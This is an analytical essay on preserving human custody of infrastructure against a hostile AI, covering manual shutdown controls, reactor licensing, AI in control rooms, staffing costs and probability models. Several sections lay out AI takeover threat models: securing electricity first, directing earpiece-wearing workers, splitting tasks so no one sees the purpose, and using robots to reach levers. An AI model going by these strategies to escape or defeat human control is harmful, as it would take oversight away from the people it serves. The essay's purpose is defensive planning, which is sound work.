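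Much of the US nuclear fleet still uses analog controls, and the NRC expects the Limerick approval to make similar projects easier, so other owners will probably copy what worked there. If Limerick's manual controls bypass the computers, that could become the normal design, but a weaker arrangement could spread just as easily.

### Reactors with nobody on site

In September 2026, engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the US, as Patel (2026) reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*. Purdue's reactor is a small research reactor, so the test shows that the method is possible but not that it would be safe at a commercial plant. Developers hope to remotely operate microreactors, which typically produce less than about 20 megawatts. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *NRC Proposes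 New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026), lists data centers and military bases among the likely customers.

US nuclear rules are already changing to allow remote operation. Part 53, a new set of reactor licensing rules, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that they were written with smaller crews and remote operation in mind.

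NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes another rule, Part 57, for mass-produced reactors with a low risk to the public. An executive order required a final version by November 23, 2026. Part 57 was not yet final in late October, when Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor rule completed under that order. The final text may differ from the proposal.

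To qualify, a reactor would have to limit the off-site radiation dose that an accident could cause to 1 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026, *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*). If the reactor's power and temperature rose, its power would have to fall again by itself, and the reactor would have to cool itself passively after shutdown. The NRC would call a plant "operator-independent" if it could stay within the dose limit without any action by its operators.

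Operators of such a plant would not need individual licenses from the NRC. If no staff mistake could cause a radiation dose above the limit, the owner could also design its own fitness-for-duty program, which covers matters such as drug testing and fatigue. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

The safety argument for this is reasonable. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that rules written for large reactors may add cost and delay to small ones without a matching gain in safety. It also warns that the rule's success will depend partly on its assumptions about remote and autonomous operation. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC specifically asked for comments on that subject.

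But a reactor can be very safe and still be outside human control. Passive cooling protects the public if something goes wrong, but it doesn't stop a reactor that is working normally from powering a data center that people are trying to shut down.

The proposal would require every plant to let its operators start a manual shutdown immediately, but at a remotely operated plant that command might have to cross a network. The proposal also anticipates plants with no personnel on site. If such a plant used more highly enriched fuel, someone would have to check the fuel inventory at least every six months, but visits that infrequent would give people little control over the reactor.

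The proposal would also permit "load following", which existing rules forbid, in which a reactor changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. Continuous monitoring by a qualified person could meet the safeguard requirement, but so could automatic controls. An assessor should treat the outside signal as a new digital path for changing the reactor's output and trace it like any other.

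Two other provisions would help preserve human custody. The staffing plan would be part of the license, so an owner could not drop a shift from it without the NRC's approval. Operators could also depart from the license conditions in an unforeseen emergency, because the NRC accepts that it can't predict every scenario. That authority would be much more useful if each reactor had a hardwired shutdown switch with a lock to keep the reactor off, and if someone could reach the switch quickly. Because factories would build these reactors to a standard design, the decision to include or omit the switch would apply to every unit.

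### AI tools in the control room

Most of the AI tools that reached control rooms by 2025 were advisory. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California began using one to search its technical documents, and the state's grid operator planned to test another that reads equipment outage reports. Neither tool operates equipment. But in 2022, an AI system controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days, and the plant later adopted the system for regular use. The plant kept its separate safety systems in place.

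On December 3, 2025, US agencies and their counterparts in six other countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives advice on using AI with industrial equipment. It says the models used close to machinery are typically predictive, such as those that spot a failing pump, while large language models mostly stay on business networks. But some industrial controllers already run small AI models, and manufacturers are building AI into more of their devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. An owner who orders a replacement part could therefore also get an AI system and a new network path.

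Several of the agencies' recommendations would help keep people in control:

- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
- AI should not actively control equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Data should flow out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network.
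- Contracts should let the operator switch AI features off, and buyers should ask whether the product works without the vendor's cloud.
- Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate instruments or what they can see and hear.

The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. This can happen even if every manual control is still in place.

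The advice is voluntary, and software could satisfy important parts of it. For instance, the agencies want AI-controlled processes to be able to revert to "traditional automation or manual". Reverting to an ordinary controller makes sense if an AI tool starts making mistakes, but it may not help if an AI system has taken over the control network, because the ordinary controller is also a computer on that network.

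AI control can also make a process harder for people to take over. Owners often install it to run equipment closer to its limits, which saves energy or raises output. After a few years, the normal settings may be impossible for a crew to hold by hand. The owner should write down slower, more forgiving operating conditions that people can manage, and the crew should practice bringing the process to those conditions.

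### Five questions before each change

The following review works for a new relay, a control-room renovation or an AI tool, and should also be used for changes that involve no equipment, such as closing a night shift. Engineers should do it before ordering anything, because keeping a handle and its wires costs little while the new panel is still being designed.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Reason to stop or redesign |
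|---|---|---|
| Can anyone alter the new device over a network? | A list of its ports, radios and update methods, checked against the device itself | Staff can't physically disconnect a remote path |
| Does the manual control act downstream of it? | A demonstration with the device off, and another with it sending the opposite command | The device can stop or reverse what the person does |
| Can a person reach the control in time? | A timed trip at night, including gates and locked doors | The trip takes longer than the hazard allows |
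| Has the site been run with the digital layer off, and when? | A dated record that names the people who took part | Nobody has done it, or those who did have left |
| Who pays for upkeep? | A named manager and a yearly budget | The money ends with the installation project |

A manual control needs to be tested both with the digital device switched off and with the device sending the opposite command. The first test shows that the handle works without the device, but hostile software would leave the device on. If a relay keeps sending "close" while someone turns the handle to "open", the breaker may reclose as soon as the person lets go. A crew can test this safely during a planned outage.

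Travel time often decides the third. Suppose the control room takes 10 minutes to notice a problem at an unstaffed site, a technician drives for 45 minutes, and getting through the doors and operating the control takes another 15. The total of 70 minutes is soon enough for a substation whose battery lasts eight hours, but too late for a tank that overflows in 30 minutes. The tank needs a mechanical device such as a float switch, or a person already on site.

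The reviewer should not work for the project's manager and should be able to block the change. Sometimes it will be right to give up the manual control, for example at a small site where neither misuse nor loss would do much harm. A senior manager should then sign a statement that says the site is losing the control and why that is acceptable. This takes a few minutes and ensures that someone actually makes the decision.

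### Proving that people can take over

Many companies would answer the fourth question with a plan that says staff will "switch to manual". A stricter rule would require the owner to show, before an AI system gets control of any equipment, that an ordinary crew, including the night shift, can run the process safely for 72 hours without the AI system.

Before the test, the owner would write down the conditions for switching the AI system off, such as corrupted sensor data, erratic control actions or an operator's suspicion that something is wrong. The operator on duty would be allowed to switch it off without asking anyone. The owner would also set a deadline for reaching stable manual operation, perhaps 30 minutes, and check whether the crew met it. After the test, the AI system would at first only give advice, while people kept running the process and compared that advice with their own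 decisions.

Skills fade and people leave, so one successful test isn't enough. The site could repeat the test every year, and the AI system could lose its authority to run equipment if the crew failed or the owner skipped it.

Such a test would be much better than an untested plan, but passing it would not prove that people could cope with a hostile control network, because the crew would still have its ordinary controllers, screens and alarms. For the few functions that matter most, the site also needs a drill with the whole digital layer off. Where a live drill could cause an accident, as at a running reactor, staff can practice on a simulator, though this won't reveal a seized valve or a missing key.

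### What it costs to keep people there

A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, illness and training bring the number to about five. As an illustration, assume that each person costs $150,000 a year and that an owner has 100 sites:

5 people × $150,000 × 100 sites = $75 million a year

Roving crews are much cheaper. The table assumes that each crew has two people on duty at all times and that each visit takes an hour, including the drive. It leaves out the cost of vehicles.

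| Arrangement | Staff | Yearly cost | Time to reach the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at each of 100 sites | 500 | $75 million | Minutes |
| Ten roving crews, each covering ten sites | 100 | $15 million | An hour for the first site, ten hours for all ten |
| One person at each of the ten most important sites, and nine crews for the rest | 140 | $21 million | Minutes at ten sites, up to ten hours elsewhere |

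If something goes wrong at one site, a roving crew does nearly as well as a resident operator for any job that can wait an hour. Resident operators have the greatest advantage when every site has trouble at once, as might happen if an AI system attacked them together. The mixed arrangement looks like the best value for most owners. It costs $6 million more than relying on crews alone, and it puts someone within minutes of the controls that matter most. Crews can also spend quiet days testing breakers and lubricating valves, which the owner should be paying for anyway.

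The size of the site strongly affects whether an owner will accept the expense. One post costs $750,000 a year, which adds about 10 cents per megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time. At a 5-megawatt microreactor it adds about $19, a large share of a typical US wholesale price. This helps explain why microreactor developers want remote operation. A roving crew shared among ten such reactors would add about $3.80.

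A company has little commercial reason to pay for someone who may never need to pull the lever, especially if the lever is mainly there to let people shut down the company's own site. Regulators could make the post a condition of the license, as Part 57 would do with staffing plans, or let utilities recover the cost from customers. If the 100 sites served two million customers, the mixed arrangement would cost each customer $10.50 a year.

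## Estimating how long human-only controls would prolong human custody

No AI takeover has happened, so there is no record from which to calculate how much longer human-only controls would keep infrastructure in human custody. Any single number of years would be a guess. Analysts can still work out what would end human custody and which of these events is likely to come first.

The duration of human custody can be measured in two ways. The first is how many hours or weeks people could hold a site during an attack. A reactor crew, for example, might manage a few days on the supplies they have. The second is how many years it would take for people to lose that ability altogether. This section is mostly about the second.

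### What people could do with custody

People who hold a facility can deny it to a hostile AI system. If a power plant's staff trip the plant, lock the breakers open and take away the keys, the AI system has to find electricity elsewhere. Denying a facility hinders the AI system a lot when there are few alternatives, as with the factories that make advanced chips, but very little when thousands of other sites would do.

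More often, custody would only cause delay, because locks and guards eventually fail. A week's delay is much more useful if people spend it disconnecting networks and warning other sites than if they spend it arguing about who is in charge.

Human custody can also expose an attack. An AI system that can't move a lever over a network has to recruit a person or send a machine, and somebody may notice either one. This could be very important to a government that doesn't know who is attacking it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants acted as senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Questioning a bribed technician might help investigators identify the attacker sooner than examining logs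 from a network that the attacker controls.

People who control something an AI system needs may be able to bargain with it, for example by keeping the power on in exchange for access to its computers. The AI system would have to believe they would cut the power if it refused. They would also need a way to check that it wasn't using the time to end its dependence on them, which is probably the hardest part.

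### Four ways custody ends

A site can lose its human-only control in a retrofit, or robots can replace the control's operators. If both remain, an AI system can still get the operators to cooperate through deception, argument, money or threats. Even if the control works and its operators stay loyal, society can come to depend so heavily on the AI system that nobody is willing to shut it down.

Custody lasts only until the earliest of these. The following example is illustrative, and the percentages are invented. Suppose that in any year a site has a 5% chance of losing the control, a 3% chance of losing its keepers' loyalty, a 2% chance that robots replace them, and a 10% chance that a shutdown becomes unthinkable. The chance of getting through the year with custody intact is:

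0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.81

At that rate, humans have an even chance of losing custody within about 3.3 years. The table shows how much different improvements would extend that time.

| Change | Even chance of losing custody within |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years |
| Robots never replace the keepers | 3.7 years |
| No retrofit ever removes the control | 4.4 years |
| The yearly risk from dependence falls from 10% to 2% | 5.7 years |

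Reducing any risk other than the largest achieves fairly little. The real risks would change over time, since the risk from robots should rise as robots improve. They are also not independent, because an AI system that had won over a plant manager could get the manager to order the retrofit.

### Physical limits against a superintelligence

Some researchers think barriers of this kind could work even against a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater start from limits in physics and mathematics that no amount of intelligence can remove. They want engineers to base security on those limits, and to state exactly what an attacker can do and how much harder each defense makes an attack.

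Their example is a secret message from Alice to Bob, which an AI system called AIvan tries to read. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to discovering new physics, and the defenders add a layer each time:

1. They take the keys off the network.
2. They put the equipment inside metal shielding that blocks radio signals.
3. They switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.
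4. They use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they never use again.

No message can move a trip lever whose rod has no motor. This protection is similar to that of a one-time pad, which hides everything but a message's length from even a perfect codebreaker who lacks the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't expect perfect protection, but they hypothesize that such safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions, forcing the attacker to rely on uncertain methods such as persuasion, which people may detect.

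People have already beaten most of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap. Shielding fails if someone carries a device out of the room, and encryption fails if someone hands over the key. If people can do this, a superintelligence presumably could too. Repeated security reviews also take years, and people may not have that long if AI improves quickly.

This reply is weaker against a mechanical lever than against barriers that only block messages. When barriers failed, the cause was often the people or procedures around them, as with the key at the Saudi plant. The disagreement is about whether people can follow a procedure for years when an attacker needs only one lapse.

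The answer depends partly on what happens after failed attempts. Suppose, as an illustration, that each attempt on a site has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of exposing the attacker, and that exposure ends the campaign. The attacker's chance of succeeding before anyone exposes it is:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%

Doubling the chance of exposure reduces this to 14%. If people detect the attempts but don't respond, the attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

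Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's work by asking what conditions are necessary for people to regain control. One proposed condition is that all large energy facilities keep a rapid shutdown that people operate physically and that nobody can bypass through computers alone. Restarting would require two people to authenticate themselves in person. Earlier sections recommend similar controls for a single site, and this proposal would extend them to the whole energy system.

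Another of Gruetzemacher's conditions is that autonomous robots stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted authorization from equipment under human control. The robots' hardware or firmware (software built into a device) would enforce this. Only hardware enforcement would come close to a human-only control, and even then someone would have to prevent the AI system from accessing the equipment that issues the authorizations.

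### Channels that no lever controls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that people have no tools that could reliably stop a superintelligence from killing them. A superintelligence could leave a well-guarded power plant alone and instead use money, hired people, a new pathogen or a technology that nobody has thought of, and defenders can't guard routes they don't know about.

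This is the most serious objection to human-only controls, and improving the levers wouldn't resolve it, because a lever at a power plant can't stop a pathogen. Gruetzemacher also suggests monitoring genetic engineering equipment, but expects such rules to be politically harder than protecting infrastructure.

A partial answer is that an AI system may need people alive. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with such a system could be as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts, a research group, replies that so many sudden deaths would probably doom the AI system too. People run the power plants and make the spare parts. Advanced chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires a supply chain with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads.

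An AI system could learn those skills first, but it would have to practice to be sure of them. AI Impacts argues that people would find it much easier to notice an AI system making chips or maintaining its own grid than to discover that it was lying about its goals.

A reader's comment on the AI Impacts article objects that it overlooks ways an AI system could reduce these problems. Chips are a good example. Suppose that a fifth of the world's AI chips fail each year and that the AI system can survive on 1% of them. The number of years before it runs short is:

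ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.8) ≈ 21 years

Twenty-one years might be long enough to build a crude chip factory. Electricity is a tighter limit, because a power plant without staff or fuel deliveries would probably stop within days or weeks, though solar panels could run a small site for longer. An AI system that planned ahead would therefore try to secure its electricity supply first. This is a reason to keep the strongest human-only controls on power plants.

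Human-only controls matter most if an AI system is dangerous but still needs a lot of equipment that people run. They matter little against a system that can kill everyone with a pathogen and would do so regardless of the consequences for itself. Nobody knows which kind of system people would face. The controls are cheap compared with what they might protect, but they don't justify building a system of the second kind.

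### Robots that could replace the keepers

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debate when AI systems will become "self-sufficient", meaning they could keep running and multiplying if every person died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

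Lee's main argument is that physical things take longer than software. Six years before the debate, Lee reported that a simple sidewalk delivery robot seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind it has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots also lack anything as good as a human hand, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is not worth buying, however clever its software. Lee expects that producing 100 million to a billion cheap, durable robots will take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype exists.

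Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. Companies have strong reasons to train AI systems in the skills of chip-factory workers, because demand for chips is growing faster than supply. Cotra also sees a route that might not need humanoid robots, in which a very capable AI system directs laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

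They also discuss what would follow if production clearly started to double every year. Cotra mentions a current figure of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production started there and kept doubling, the total built would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. So a hundredfold disagreement about how many robots an AI system needs changes the date when it would have enough by only seven years. Lee accepts that manufacturing can follow a predictable curve like this but says reliability may not.

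Recent results support parts of both views. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs per task, then ten attempts in new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks and fitted a part onto a moving cart every time. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

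Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move it.

Real robots are also doing useful work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls robot arms and hands. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right order with 96% success. The company did not say how long the trial lasted or how many attempts it included (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The previous model's skills were uneven. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in (Humanoid.guide, *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*).

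Progress has been speeding up. Across the five benchmarks tracked in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Robots are still slow, and most of Playground's real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but these results make Lee's 50-year median look rather long.

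An AI system needs much less than self-sufficiency to defeat one human-only control. Running a plant takes thousands of successful actions, and a robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time finishes a 50-step job without a mistake only 13% of the time. Pulling a lever takes one success, and the robot can usually try again. A lever is therefore no longer a human-only control once a software-controlled robot can reach it.

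An owner can lose custody of a site decades before robots could run the world's economy. Robots that inspect or clean a plant should not be able to enter the rooms with its most important controls. Lee suggests that machines could have bigger knobs for robots with clumsy hands. Bigger knobs may make sense in a factory but would be a mistake on an emergency shutdown valve.

### People with cameras and earpieces

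Cotra and Lee also discuss a case between today's world and full self-sufficiency. People still do physical work, but they wear head cameras and get instructions from an AI system through an earpiece. They don't need expertise because the AI system has it. Lee hopes people would not put up with this, but thinks it could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

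Manual controls do not keep infrastructure in human custody if the people operating them follow an AI system's instructions. An inspector at such a site would find every manual control in place with a person standing next to it, but the AI system would decide when each lever moves. It could get something dangerous done by splitting the job so that one person fetched a key, another carried it across the site and a third turned it, with none of them knowing why. A two-person rule would add little protection if the same AI system were instructing both people.

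Human custody depends on whether the workers understand their work and can refuse to do it. An assessor could ask a worker to explain what a valve does and what would happen if it stayed shut. The assessor could also run a shift without the earpieces. If nobody can work the site without them, humans have probably already lost custody, regardless of what equipment is installed. It also matters whether the workers can talk to each other privately, because a whole crew that refuses is much harder to replace than one person.

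The number of people an AI system needs affects how easily those people could refuse together. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and imagines that number falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the work. Lee thinks the number would stay much higher because the remaining jobs are scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile has one task that its robots can't do, somebody has to be at that mine.

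With a world population of about 8 billion, an AI system that needs 10 million people has to get the cooperation of one person in 800, while one that needs a thousand has to get one in 8 million. A strike could seriously hurt the first system, but the second could manage with people it had bribed, threatened or converted. Cotra would like somebody to map how many people each step of AI production needs and track the number over time, which would probably be the best available measure of how much bargaining power people have left.

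### A shutdown that nobody can bear

Six properties can make a dangerous AI system hard to unplug, and human-only controls help much more with some of them than with others.

| Property | What goes wrong | How much a human-only control helps |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system gains power before people can react | Only if someone is already beside the control |
| Concealment | Nobody notices the danger | Not much, unless the system has to recruit someone to get past the control |
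| Redundancy | The system keeps running when one part stops | Only if people can stop enough of the parts |
| Dependence | Shutting the system down would hurt the people who rely on it | Not at all |
| Defense | The system protects itself with weapons, hacking, propaganda or the law | It can keep some weapons out of the system's reach |
| Spread | The system copies itself faster than people can find the copies | A lot early on, and less later |

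Dependence may be the most dangerous of the six, because it can build up before anyone has a reason to worry. Hospitals, food distributors and banks adopt AI systems because they work well, and their customers and employees would then suffer from a shutdown and argue against it. Some people would also object out of affection for an AI companion. A dangerous system may run on the same computers as all the useful ones, and people might refuse to turn those computers off over a small chance of disaster.

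Humans can therefore lose custody even while every manual control still works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when people no longer have a realistic way to take control back. A shutdown is hardly a realistic way if it would starve a city.

Gruetzemacher's remedy is to make shutdowns less harmful. A large-scale shutdown of power and production could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. Leaders are more likely to order one if they know the harm will be manageable. Their greater willingness also makes the threat of a shutdown more credible, so an AI system considering a takeover has more reason to hold back.

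A simple calculation shows how preparation affects the decision. A shutdown is worth ordering if:

p > C ÷ (s × H)

Here p is the chance that the AI system is taking over, C is the harm from the shutdown, s is the chance that the shutdown works, and H is the harm from a takeover. The table gives the lowest p that would justify the order for some illustrative cases.

| Harm from the shutdown, compared with a takeover | Shutdown works 50% of the time | Shutdown works 90% of the time |
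|---|---|---|
| 20% as bad | 40% | 22% |
| 2% as bad | 4% | 2% |

Human-only controls move a society from the left column to the right by making the shutdown more likely to work. Stored food, backup water pumps and hospital generators move it from the top row to the bottom, and in this example they make more difference than the controls do. Adding these supplies to good controls lowers how sure leaders would need to be before acting from 22% to 2%, a level they might reach weeks earlier.

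Leaders who will act on a 2% chance will sometimes shut down a harmless system. Deterrence could also fail. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks because it has little to lose.

Preparation has to come before the crisis. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises thought that current capabilities would not be enough against such an attack, and that a rogue AI system might have spread too far for anyone to respond effectively. They wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although no country has acted on their work.

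### If 100 sites each hold with 95% probability

The following example is illustrative. Suppose 100 sites have good human-only controls, and each has a 0.95 chance of holding out against an AI system, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

Yet on average 95 of them hold. Whether this is a disaster or a success depends on how many sites the AI system needs. The last column of the table adds a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a forged national order or a flaw in a widely used lock, defeats the controls at every site at once.

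| Sites the AI system needs | Chance it gets them | Chance with a possible common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 20 | About 1 in 10 million | 5% |

Human custody is weak if an AI system needs to control only one site, as it would with a nuclear weapon or a data center where a small AI system could survive and copy itself. Custody is strong if the system needs most of the sites, as it might to power many copies of itself.

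The common cause adds little to the risk when the AI system needs one site, but it accounts for nearly all of the risk when the system needs 20. Owners protecting a large group of sites should therefore vary the locks, suppliers and chains of command across them, even if that makes maintenance more expensive.

If people hold most of the sites, they can delay the AI system for a long time even if they don't stop it. If the 100 sites are equally large data centers and people shut down 95 of them, the system keeps 5% of its computing power. Work that depends directly on computing would take 20 times as long, so a one-year project would take 20 years. The delay would be shorter if the system found a more efficient method or more computers elsewhere.

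Having people at the sites also makes a threat to shut the sites down more believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND researcher, considers a proposal for countries to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's AI facilities. It argues that either country would probably need nuclear weapons to hit hundreds of targets in the other's territory. Staff with access to the breakers could shut the sites down without weapons, but someone would have to persuade staff at hundreds of companies to act at about the same time.

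The odds improve greatly for people when an AI system needs every step in a chain. Suppose that making advanced chips takes ten essential steps, each at a different company, and that each company has only an even chance of holding out. The AI system gets all ten with probability:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Moderately good custody at each of ten such companies could therefore protect more than excellent custody at 100 interchangeable data centers. But withholding new chips could take years to hurt an AI system that already had a large stock, so people would have to start well before they were certain of the danger.
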